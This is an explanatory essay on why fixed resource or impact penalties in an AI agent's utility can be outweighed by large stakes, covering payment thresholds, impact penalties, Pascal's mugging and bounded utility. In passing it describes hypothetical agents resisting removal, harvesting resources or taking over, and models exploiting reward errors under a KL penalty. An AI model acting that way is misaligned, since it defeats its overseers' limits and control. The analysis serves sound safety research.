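# Why large stakes can outweigh fixed resource penalties in an agent's utility

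## What a resource penalty is and what it is meant to do

A resource penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's objective and that grows with the resources the agent uses, such as money, energy, computing power or time. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to pursue an objective, and the penalty is meant to make it complete its task with modest resources and then stop. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each unit used. The agent weighs this penalty against what it stands to gain, so a rate that limits resource use on a small task may do very little on a large one.

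### Agents that maximise expected utility

The theory behind such penalties treats the agent as a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

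EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The agent picks the action with the highest total. A gamble that yields 10 units of utility with probability 0.3, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 2 units.

Few working programs calculate this sum explicitly. The model matters in AI safety largely because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. An agent with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens, which theorists call a Dutch book. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* rejects a common pessimistic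 argument based on these ideas. According to this argument, useful AIs will not let others exploit them, so they will maximise some utility function, and utility maximisers want more resources because more resources nearly always help a little. Even an agent that cares only about one particular house would want more power, because it would make the house slightly safer.

Suppose the house is safe with probability 0.999, and a private army would raise that to 0.9999. If a safe house has a utility of 1 and nothing else counts, the army adds 0.0009 to expected utility, so the agent will raise one. A small goal therefore gives no protection against this, but a penalty on armies would, and the theorem does not rule one out. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that a utility function may depend on an agent's whole trajectory, meaning the history of states it met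 and actions it took, and not only on the final state of the world. A house kept safe for $50 can therefore have a higher utility than the same house kept safe for $50 million.

The essay's examples are a trading agent that gains utility by copying a profit-seeking trader when the trade is legal and by not trading when it is illegal, and a chess program that considers only legal moves. The essay concedes that preferences about actions can be hard to train, because courts take far longer to judge a trade than the market takes to show a profit or loss. Preferences about resource use are probably easier to train, because bank cards and cloud accounts record spending as it happens.

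### The objective with a price in it

With a fixed price per unit, the objective is

U = u − λc

The agent maximises U = u − λc, where u is the utility it gets from the task itself, c is the amount of resource it uses (in dollars, say), and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the utility it loses for each further unit of resource. λ works as an exchange rate, since dollars and success at a task have no common unit until the designer chooses one.

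Suppose a household agent has to find a replacement part for a dishwasher. Finding the right part is worth 100 units of utility, and finding none is worth 0. The agent has four options, and the last four columns of the table give each option's expected U at four prices.

| Action | Chance of success | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
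| Search second-hand listings | 0.70 | $5 | 70 | 65 | **60** | −30 |
| Buy from a dealer | 0.95 | $20 | 95 | **75** | 55 | −305 |
| Buy from two dealers, in case one sends the wrong part | 0.97 | $45 | **97** | 52 | 7 | −803 |

At a penalty rate of zero, the agent buys from both dealers, because doing so raises the chance of success by two percentage points and spending carries no penalty. At a rate of 1 it buys from one dealer, at 2 it tries the second-hand listings, and at 20 it leaves the dishwasher broken. The useful rates are between these extremes.

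The penalty also gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose the part has arrived and the agent is 99.9% sure that it fits. Another check that raised its confidence to 99.99% would add 0.09 units of expected utility. With no penalty, the agent makes that check and then looks for another. At λ = 1, it makes the check only if it costs less than nine cents. Designers hope the penalty will lead the agent to finish the errand without spending more to remove the last bit of doubt.

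### A street lamp with a budget

An early proposal of this kind appeared on LessWrong, an online forum. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel published interviews there in which he asked researchers how dangerous they thought AI might become. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* lists his questions. Under one of the interviews, readers argued about whether a narrow goal keeps an AI's influence narrow. One reader thought it doesn't, and gave the example of a system that has to keep a street corner at a constant level of illumination. The Sun's daily rising and setting might be a problem for such a system.

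Another reader, writing as an engineer, answered that no engineer would ask for a constant level of brightness, only for a broad and serviceable band. Critics replied that a sufficiently capable lamp controller would still notice that people might one day remove the lamp or dig up the road, that asteroids might destroy it, and that people were burning energy it could use for later lighting. On this view, the controller would get rid of humanity and harvest the rest of the universe to keep the street lit at the lower edge of the band for a trillion years.

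The engineer then gave the lamp a fuller objective:

F(light at the detectors) − G(resources used)

F is flat within the band of acceptable light levels and falls smoothly on either side, so the lamp gains nothing by perfecting the light within the band. Several sensors around the corner measure the light, and F would probably allow for broken or covered sensors. F accumulates for only five years because the designers expect to review the system by then. G is convex, so each further unit of resource adds a larger penalty than the one before. G might rise smoothly or shoot up at some level far beyond any reasonable use, and how fast it rises matters a good deal.

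Such a lamp would stop considering asteroids because a defence could add almost nothing to its expected utility. Suppose it earns one unit of utility for each well-lit night over five years, or about 1,800 units at most. If the chance that an asteroid destroys the lamp in that time is one in ten million, a perfect defence adds less than 0.0002 units. Asteroids that arrive in the sixth year do not affect its utility. G also penalizes the resources used in thinking about asteroids, so the lamp stops thinking about them once it expects no countermeasure to gain more utility than it loses to the penalty. The engineer also drew the stronger conclusion that the lamp might reject a plan that was certain to succeed, if the penalty for the plan exceeded the value of the lighting it would save over the lamp's remaining life.

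He did not claim that the lamp would be harmless in every respect. He expected it to resist removal before the five years were up, because an early removal was more likely to be hostile than authorised. He also granted that the lamp had to price resources correctly and that someone might tamper with the prices. He thought it was hard to write a machine-readable definition of "resources directed towards this goal", but that the builders of any AI able to make such plans would already have done so. That last assumption is optimistic, because an AI may understand what its designers mean by a resource while its objective counts something else.

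The lamp maximises F − G, although the engineer called it a satisficer, the usual word for an agent that accepts the first option that is good enough. Its behaviour is modest only because of the sizes of the two terms. One of his readers came close to making this point. He thought the design should work where the best attainable F varies little and resource use is heavily penalised, but that there would be more room for trouble if uncertainty were wider or thinking used few resources. He pictured a lamp that played the stock market to cover its own costs. Another reader compared the lamp to himself. He liked to eat something tasty every day, and becoming dictator of the Earth would improve his chances, but he did not bother because there were much easier ways to get dinner. He added that some minds might find taking over the world much easier than he would, or might badly underestimate how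 hard it is.

### Penalties and hard caps

The lamp's budget is part of its objective, whereas a hard cap is enforced from outside the agent. For example, a bank declines the card after $50, or an operating system ends the process after an hour. The cap stops further resource use whatever the agent's objective is.

An agent under a $50 cap cannot spend a fifty-first dollar, even if that dollar would prevent a fire. With a penalty instead of a cap, the agent spends the dollar if what it buys is worth more than the penalty. This is the main attraction of penalties, but it also makes them doubtful limits, because an agent that has overestimated what is at stake will spend the dollar too. A very large penalty written into the objective may look like a cap, but it remains a penalty because the agent still calculates whether to pay it.

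Ordinary software is mostly restricted from the outside. A program for designing circuits can adjust the width of a transistor, but it cannot reach the controls of the production line, so there is no need to ask what the production line is worth to it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* predicts that many customers and AI companies will want agents with a bounded range of actions because they do not want a malfunctioning agent to lose all their digital resources.

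An AI can use a resource that nobody listed without breaking a cap or incurring a penalty. In another forum discussion, a participant suggested limiting an AI to ten kilograms of matter, ten megajoules of energy, no human lives and nothing with a market value above $1,000, but immediately realized that it might use up something nobody had thought to list.

### Why work on impact penalties applies

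Much of the relevant theory concerns a different quantity. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without changing the world in any important way. They gave it the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is the utility from the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ (mu) sets how much impact matters relative to the task. For a baseline they took the world in which the AI never came on. One of their measures of R uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and asks how far switching on the AI shifts the probability of any combination of them.

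Put λ for μ and c for R, and this is the objective of the agent with the dishwasher. The agent prefers action a to action b when

u(a) − u(b) > λ × [c(a) − c(b)]

that is, when the extra utility from the task exceeds the price times the extra cost. Nothing in the inequality depends on whether c stands for dollars, kilowatt-hours or disturbance to the air over Dhaka. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent puts expected values on both sides.

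Armstrong and Levinstein warn about the obvious way to set μ, which is to start so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. A million small reductions might produce no action, and the next might take the AI straight past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. The same can happen with a penalty on spending money. If the only plan that works costs $10,000, then as the designer lowers the penalty, the agent goes straight from spending nothing to spending $10,000.

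Some of the problems Armstrong and Levinstein raise apply only to penalties on impact. Almost anything an AI does may have large effects, since people might report the mere fact that it had acted, so the two feared that no value of μ might be safe. A penalty on spending avoids this problem because the amount spent doesn't depend on who hears about it. They also note that the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, so R is not a utility function in the ordinary sense, and an agent might try to change a goal of that kind. A cost in dollars depends on what actually happens and fits the standard theory without adjustment.

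Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have a maximum so that the AI would never accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain, and they described R as having no upper limit. But the measure based on Dhaka and Shanghai is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed μ. An AI that could gain more than μ could accept the full penalty and change the world as much as it liked. A penalty measured in dollars has no such limit, but a large enough gain will still outweigh any particular penalty.

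The same thing happens with the dishwasher agent. At λ = 2, it spent $5 on the second-hand listings and would not pay $45 for two dealers. Now suppose the part is for a hospital's dialysis machine and is worth 10,000 units instead of 100, while the suppliers, their chances of success and λ stay the same. The expected utility is now 6,990 for the listings, 9,460 for one dealer and 9,610 for two, so the agent buys from both dealers.

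## Working out the stake at which the agent pays

The agent began to accept the $45 bill when the part's value was somewhere between 100 and 10,000 units. If the penalty is linear, a designer who knows the agent's options can find that value with a line or two of algebra.

### The payment rule

Suppose an agent has two plans. Plan A is worth 10 units of utility and uses 2 units of resource. Plan B is worth 14 and uses 12. At λ = 1, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 14 − 12 = 2, so the agent chooses A. Now multiply the value of both plans by some factor k and leave their costs alone. The agent prefers B when

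14k − 12 > 10k − 2

which simplifies to 4k > 10, or k > 2.5. At exactly 2.5 the plans tie at 23 each, and at 3 plan B wins by 30 to 28. For any two plans, the agent switches to the more expensive one when

k > λ × (extra cost) / (extra utility)

where the extra utility is the difference between the plans at their original values.

B is worth more than its penalty even at those original values, so an agent without plan A would choose B over doing nothing. Removing plan A can therefore raise resource use from 2 to 12 with no change in the stake or the penalty rate. Anyone auditing a penalty has to know the agent's alternatives as well as the value of its goal.

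When the only alternative is to do nothing, the rule gives a limit on the resources the agent will use. Let the stake, V, be the difference in utility between success and doing nothing. The limit is V/λ for a plan that is certain to work and pV/λ for one that works with probability p.

With several plans, each step up has its own threshold. For the spare part at λ = 2, buying from one dealer adds 0.25 to the chance of success and $15 to the cost of searching the second-hand listings. The agent takes that step when 0.25V > 2 × 15, so when V is above 120. The same sum for the other steps gives the whole schedule:

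| Stake V | Plan chosen | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 14 | Do nothing | $0 |
| 14 to 120 | Search second-hand listings | $5 |
| 120 to 2,500 | Buy from one dealer | $20 |
| Above 2,500 | Buy from two dealers | $45 |

These thresholds apply to expected cost, and the agent can end up spending more. Suppose each try at a task costs $30 and works half the time, success is worth 100 units, and λ = 1. A try adds 50 units of expected utility for a penalty of 30, so the agent tries. After four failures it has spent $120, which is more than V/λ ($100). But the penalty for that spending applies whatever the agent does next, so a fifth try has the same expected net gain as the first, 20 units. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds spends $60 on average, but in one run out of eight it spends more than $100.

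Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved a result of this kind in *Selecting Computations* for an agent that incurs a fixed penalty for each computation it makes before choosing an action. The expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it knew beforehand how every option would turn out. If that value is 0.2 units and the penalty is 0.001, the agent makes at most 200 computations on average. Making the stake ten times larger raises that limit to 2,000.

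Hay and colleagues also found a case in which the number of simulations in a single run has no limit. The agent compares an option that works half the time with one that works either a third or two thirds of the time, and it can simulate the second option any number of times. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the agent continues as long as the numbers of successes and failures are equal or differ by one, and that can last indefinitely.

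### Only the ratio of stake to price matters

Multiplying all rewards by k turns the objective into

ku − λc = k × [u − (λ/k)c]

The k outside the brackets multiplies every plan's score equally, so it cannot change which plan ranks first. Raising all rewards tenfold therefore has the same effect on the ranking as dividing λ by ten. Setting λ = 1 may impose a severe penalty on an agent whose best outcome is worth 5 and a trivial one on an agent whose best outcome is worth a million. A designer who rescales the rewards without rescaling λ changes how much the penalty matters relative to them.

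Large stakes can outweigh a fixed penalty because the penalty is subtracted from the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which deals with language models that use resources to explore before they answer, instead multiplies the reward by a discount between 0 and 1. If each unit of resource takes 5% off the remaining value, plan A scores 10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.0 and plan B scores 14 × 0.95¹² ≈ 7.6. Multiply both values by a thousand and A still wins, by about 9,000 to 7,600. Such an agent is no more willing to use resources on a vital task than on a trivial one, provided the chances of success and the resources needed are the same.

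### Sorting plans by the price at which they become best

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out how to build a schedule like the one for the spare part from any finite list of plans. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner, who was studying how much impact to allow an AI and wanted a safe gap between the reasonable plans and the catastrophic ones. His example is an AI called Frank, which fetches the pinkest object it can find but should not go far to get it. Pinkness stands for utility and distance for impact. Frank maximises

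u(a) − I(a)/R

where I(a) is the impact of plan a and R is an exchange rate between impact and utility. Put cost in place of impact and this is the linear penalty with λ = 1/R, so a high R means a low price. (A note in the essay has Frank growing more cautious as R rises, but the formula and the rest of the essay have it growing more daring.)

When R is close to zero, Frank picks the best of the plans with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. As R rises, Frank switches to plans with more utility and more impact. Each plan is best over a single range of R, so Frank never returns to an earlier plan as R increases.

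TurnTrout's Theorem 4, the domination criterion, locates each change. If plan a′ has more utility than plan a and at least as much impact, the agent strictly prefers a′ when

R > [I(a′) − I(a)] / [u(a′) − u(a)]

This is the same payment rule with 1/R in place of λ. For plans A and B, the right-hand side is 10/4 = 2.5, as before. The agent started at λ = 1, which means R = 1. A designer can move it to plan B by either raising R to 2.5 or multiplying the rewards by 2.5.

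TurnTrout illustrates the criterion with three chores. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for one hour. Nobody should tend the garden, because mowing pays more for the same time. The newspaper round takes three more hours than mowing and pays $25 more, so it is the best choice only for someone who values an hour at less than about $8.33. This threshold is below the round's average pay of $11.25 an hour, because someone who values an hour at $11.25 gains $8.75 by mowing and nothing from the round.

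Such deals always get worse as the agent moves up the list (TurnTrout's Theorem 8). For the spare part, searching the listings costs about $7 per unit of success probability added, going from there to one dealer costs $60 per unit, and adding a second dealer costs $1,250 per unit, so each step needs a larger stake than the last.

By Corollary 7, once R is high enough, the agent chooses a plan with the greatest available utility, whatever its impact, and keeps to it at every higher R. It then acts as a plain maximiser, except that it still chooses the plan with the least impact when several are equally good. Since raising the stake has the same effect as raising R, the agent looking for a spare part reaches this state at V = 2,500 and would buy from two dealers at any higher stake. If its options also included a third dealer and a private workshop, it would move on to those as the stake rose.

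The stake needed to reach the limit depends on the gap in utility between the best plan and the next best. TurnTrout gives an upper bound on R, the best plan's impact divided by that gap, but admits that it is useless in realistic settings. If a computer stores utilities as 32-bit numbers, the gap might be one ten-millionth, which makes the bound ten million times the plan's impact. The agent may therefore never switch to the best plan for the last tiny gain in success. It can still move through most of the high-impact plans as the stakes rise, because the earlier switches need much smaller stakes.

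A commenter, Donald Hobson, said he would rather have a constraint than a scaling factor. He imagined a plan with 10⁵⁰ units of impact and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ units of utility, which would probably involve taking over the universe. No ordinary penalty would stop that plan. TurnTrout answered that his own utilities lie between 0 and 1. That bound rules out a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but the penalty's safety then depends on it.

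### Tasks where spending jumps and tasks where it creeps up

An all-or-nothing task has a single threshold. If a job needs a $10,000 machine and is certain to succeed with it, an agent with λ = 1 spends nothing at a stake of 9,999 and $10,000 at a stake of 10,001. In a hundred trials at small stakes, the agent would spend nothing every time, and an observer could not tell from those trials that it would spend $10,000 at a larger stake.

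On many other tasks each extra dollar helps a little, and less than the dollar before it. Suppose spending c gives a chance of success of 1 − e^(−c/τ). Here τ (tau) is the amount of spending that cuts the chance of failure to about 37% of its previous level. The agent maximises

V(1 − e^(−c/τ)) − λc

One more unit of spending adds (V/τ)e^(−c/τ) to expected utility and takes away λ. The agent spends until these are equal, at an amount c*:

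(V/τ)e^(−c*/τ) = λ

e^(−c*/τ) = λτ/V

c* = τ ln(V/λτ)

If V is less than λτ, even the first dollar costs more than it gains, and the agent spends nothing. Above that point, multiplying the stake by ten adds τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ, to its spending, however high the stake already was. With τ = $10 and λ = 1:

| Stake V | Highest acceptable cost, V/λ | Actual spending, c* | Remaining chance of failure |
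|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $23 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $46 | 1% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $69 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $115 | 0.001% |

At a stake of a million, the agent would pay up to a million dollars if success required it, but it pays only $115 because success is cheap. If τ rises to $10,000, with the same stake and price, the agent spends about $46,000. Low spending on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of how much the agent would spend on a hard one.

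*CODA* (2026) applies the same stopping condition to language models, with λ as the penalty per token (a word or part of a word). The model should keep reasoning until one more token would raise its chance of a correct answer by no more than λ. It reaches that point early on easy questions. Giving harder questions even more tokens than this rule allows amounts to lowering λ for them.

Repeated attempts at one problem are a real example of the exponential curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* points out that if a model's attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially with their number. Averaged over many problems, however, the chance of failure can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some problems are very hard. This slower curve matters for an agent that cannot tell how hard its problem is. If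 doubling its spending only halves the chance of failure, the best amount to spend grows with the square root of the stake. A tenfold stake then multiplies spending by about 3.2, whereas under the exponential curve it would add a fixed amount.

The logarithmic formula also assumes that the agent commits the money in advance, as it does when it runs all its attempts at once. If it can check each result before paying for the next attempt, and failures don't change its estimate of its chances, it either never starts or continues until it succeeds, like the agent with the $30 tries.

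Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured how much repeated attempts help on 100 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. One attempt by Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, succeeded 42% of the time, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 85% of the tasks. If an attempt cost $1, λ were 1 and the agent could always pick out a successful attempt, the other 31 would be worth buying at any stake above about 72. But when the model chose among its own 32 attempts, it picked a correct one only 54% of the time, which raises that threshold to about 254. An agent that assumes it will recognise a good result therefore buys extra attempts at stakes too low to justify them.

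### Why paying more can be correct

Designers use a penalty instead of a ban so that an agent can do more when its goal is urgent. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) described a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool, with a bucket of water in the way. Kicking the bucket into the pool may be harmless or impossible to undo, depending on what people care about in the water. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who posts as Vika, replied with a case in which the robot must put out a fire at the other end of the pool. She wrote that the designer would then set a low weight on the impact penalty, and the robot could take the irreversible step. She gave this as her reason for weighing reward against a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible actions, and Armstrong agreed.

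Lowering the penalty's weight during a fire has the same effect as raising the reward for putting the fire out. If the robot's utility already reflects the value of what the fire would destroy, neither needs adjusting. A robot that loses 50 units for kicking a bucket will kick it to save a house worth 10,000 units, but will walk around it to fetch a towel worth 5.

The bucket may have a value of its own, though. In one of Armstrong's variants, it holds the water from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that, for this kind of reason, a useful measure of impact probably has to contain some information about human preferences. A designer needs much less of that information when the penalty is in dollars, since one dollar in an account is as good as another.

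Public health systems use prices in the same way. NICE, which decides whether medicines are good value for England's health service, has a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year of life in full health or its equivalent. At the top of that range, a drug that adds a tenth of such a year can cost up to £3,500, and one that adds ten years can cost up to £350,000. A flat limit of £3,500 per patient would rule out some very expensive treatments that NICE accepts because they do a great deal of good, such as a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease.

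A more general argument also supports charging every task the same price. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, a paper on dividing limited resources among uses, shows that if a planner finds a solution by putting prices on resources, no other division of the same total would do better. At λ = 2, the agent spends $5 on the dishwasher part and $45 on the dialysis part, and gets 70 + 9,700 = 9,770 units from the two tasks. If a manager instead capped each task at $25, the agent's best option would be to buy each part from one dealer, for 95 + 9,500 = 9,595 units. The method may still fail to find a solution for a particular budget, because some plans are not the best choice at any price.

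### When the agent misjudges the stake

All of this assumes that the numbers in the agent's objective match what is at stake. An objective that values every benefit at three times its true worth has the same effect as cutting the resource penalty to a third. The agent choosing between A and B would then pick B, because its objective scores B 2 units higher than A. By the true values, B uses 10 more units of resource than A for only 4 more units of benefit, so it is 6 units worse.

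Misjudging a single plan can lead the agent to accept the penalty when it shouldn't. If it values B at 21 instead of 14 and values A correctly, B wins by 9 to 8. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan from a long list will also tend to pick plans it has overrated, because overrating raises their scores. An agent can also avoid the penalty when it should accept it. A robot whose objective leaves out fires will walk around the bucket while the house burns, however small the penalty.

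Agents can also be right about the value of success and wrong about its probability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine coding contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them. Every model they tested overestimated its chances. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so their overconfidence led them to accept bad contracts. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failures and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and earned more, though it became no better at telling which ones it could do.

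Suvarna and colleagues found the same fault in newer models. Before starting a task, GLM-5.2, a much larger model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two sets of tasks and by 15 on the harder. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. On the easier set, it expected to succeed about 80% of the time but succeeded 42% of the time. With a stake of 100 and λ = 1, it would pay up to $80 for an attempt worth $42. With a stake of 10,000, it would pay up to $8,000 for an attempt worth $4,200, so the same error in confidence could waste 100 times as much money.

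Large errors in the reward can make a penalty almost completely ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the usual way of training a language model on human ratings. A second model predicts the ratings and supplies the reward. The objective subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities depart from the original model's. They proved that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement.

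A model can gain a large expected reward despite the penalty by behaving normally nearly all the time. Suppose the original model produces an absurd output once in a hundred million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. A new model that produces it once in a thousand attempts gains about 1,000 units of expected reward. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.01, so the penalty would have to be near 100,000 per unit of divergence to stop it, and that would also stop most useful training.

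Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. For one of them, producing the best output their search found 1% of the time would have added only 0.026 units of reward, for a KL divergence of more than 13. So they did not observe the failure, though they thought future rewards might have heavier tails, and they noted that a light-tailed or bounded reward would prevent it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards (2026)* replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which limits how much weight the trained model can shift to outputs with extreme rewards. It proves that for a broad class of rewards, a fixed limit on that divergence also limits the reward a model can gain.

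## Putting a bound on the stake

No finite price can restrain an agent whose utility has no upper limit. Suppose a plan costs c and has a probability p of winning a prize worth V. The agent prefers the plan to doing nothing when pV > λc, so any prize worth more than λc/p is enough. If the plan costs $10,000 and works with a probability of one in a billion, and λ = 1, the prize has to be worth more than

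1 × 10,000 / 0.000000001 = 10¹³

or ten trillion units. Raising λ to 1,000 raises that figure to 10¹⁶. A utility function without a maximum has outcomes above both figures, and above the threshold for any other price a designer might choose.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Imagine an agent that gains 100 units for every dishwasher that gets repaired, with no limit on the number. A stranger asks it for $10,000 and promises to repair 200 billion dishwashers in return. The agent gives the stranger a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping the promise. At λ = 1, the expected gain is 20,000 units and the penalty is 10,000, so the agent sends the money.

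Philosophers call this kind of swindle Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is better than any earthly reward. According to a forum summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a theory is open to such muggings if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value dictate what to do. The mugger needs very little credibility, because he can offset the agent's doubts by naming a larger stake.

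A series of reasonable-looking bets can end just as badly. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the probability that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

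Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such bets has at least one of three unpleasant features. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure payoff. Under a timid theory, a slight fall in probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

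An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when it has no upper limit on value. Without a limit, there is always some prize worth more than 1/p times the sure payoff, so a chance p of winning it is better than the payoff. Replacing the sure payoff with the penalty λc gives the argument against fixed penalties. An agent with a limit stops accepting the devil's swaps early. If y years are worth 1 − e^(−y/100), which never exceeds 1, the agent accepts three swaps and stops at 1,000 years with a probability of 0.997. The value of 1,000 years is already so close to the maximum that no number of extra years would make up for losing another 0.1% of the probability.

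Unbounded utility can even lead to contradictions. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, considers an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each outcome with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up is always an improvement. A sure 3, for example, becomes an even chance of 9, which is worth 4.5. But all the probabilities stay the same. The chance of winning 3, for instance, is now half the original 1/4 chance of winning 1, which is 1/8 as before. The agent would therefore have to prefer the lottery to itself.

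Christiano thinks the easiest way out by far is to reject unbounded utilities, though he isn't sure that people can reject their own preferences. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines an older proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent with unbounded utility is vulnerable to Dutch books, under reasonable assumptions about its beliefs.

Some of Christiano's readers replied that unbounded utility is harmless if enormous prizes are unlikely enough. For a fixed penalty to work, the probability has to fall at least as fast as the prize grows. If the chance of winning V is never more than 1,000/V, no single prize adds more than 1,000 units of expected utility, and an agent with λ = 1 never spends more than $1,000 on one. But a far larger number takes only a few more characters to write, and one reader argued that an agent that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities can't make the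 probabilities fall fast enough. This defence also requires the designer to trust the agent's estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to check.

### What bounded utility costs

Bounded utility has odd consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If ten billion years is already very near the upper limit, the agent chooses the first gamble, giving up an even chance of vastly more happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. The value of helping people here would also depend on how well things had gone in remote galaxies, because a universe near the limit has little room for improvement.

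An agent near its maximum also gives a lot of weight to unlikely cases in which it isn't. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the past was good, as it almost certainly was. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the past was horrible. If value is bounded, the second policy may be better, because only a horrible past leaves much room for improvement. An agent that is nearly sure it has finished an errand is in a similar position, because it can gain more only if it has failed.

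A comment under Christiano's essay quotes the objection that "the utility function is not up for grabs", meaning that someone who wants more life without limit can't stop wanting it just to avoid a paradox. The objection is much weaker for an errand agent, because its designer chooses its utility function. The household that owns the dishwasher loses nothing if its agent doesn't care about 200 billion others.

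### A limit in dollars

Besides a maximum for the task's utility u and none for the penalty, Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the AI to be able to get close to that maximum fairly easily. With a penalty on spending, the same recipe gives a limit in dollars. Let u lie between 0 and 1, and let λ be 0.002 per dollar. Then for every plan

expected U ≤ 1 − 0.002 × expected cost

If the expected cost is above $500, the right-hand side is negative. A plan that costs nothing and is worth 0 scores 0, so it beats every plan with an expected cost above $500. The $500 limit is the largest possible stake, 1, divided by the price, 0.002.

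The limit holds even if the agent is very wrong about its chances of success or how much good it will do, because no estimate can put the expected value of u above 1. The stranger's offer to repair 200 billion dishwashers is now worth at most a billionth of a unit, so the agent would pay him at most a twenty-thousandth of a cent.

If the agent can get close to the maximum u cheaply, it will usually spend far less than $500. Suppose a $10 plan already has an expected u of 0.99. No other plan can add more than 0.01, so the agent will spend at most another $5. If the best cheap plan reaches only 0.5, the agent may spend another $250. This extra protection depends on the cheap plan being available, so if the only cheap supplier closes, the agent may spend up to $500.

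The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a single bill can be much larger. A plan that has a 1% chance of costing $40,000 and is otherwise free has an expected cost of $400. Its penalty is 0.8, so the agent will choose it over doing nothing if its chance of success is above 80%. A 0.01% chance of a $4 million bill has the same penalty. The guarantee makes very large bills unlikely, since the probability of spending $50,000 or more can't exceed 1% if the expected cost is at most $500. But these limits rely on the agent's own estimates of cost. If the chance of the $40,000 bill is really 10%, the plan's true expected cost is $4,000.

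Utility also needs a minimum, because a maximum alone doesn't protect the agent against threats. Suppose a mugger threatens to bring about an outcome worth −10¹³, and the agent thinks there is one chance in a billion that he can do it. The threat lowers the agent's expected utility by 10,000 units, so at λ = 0.002 the agent would pay up to $5 million to remove the threat. If u ranges from −1 to 1 and doing nothing leads to the worst outcome, the limit on expected cost is 2/0.002, or $1,000.

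### The broomstick and the cauldron

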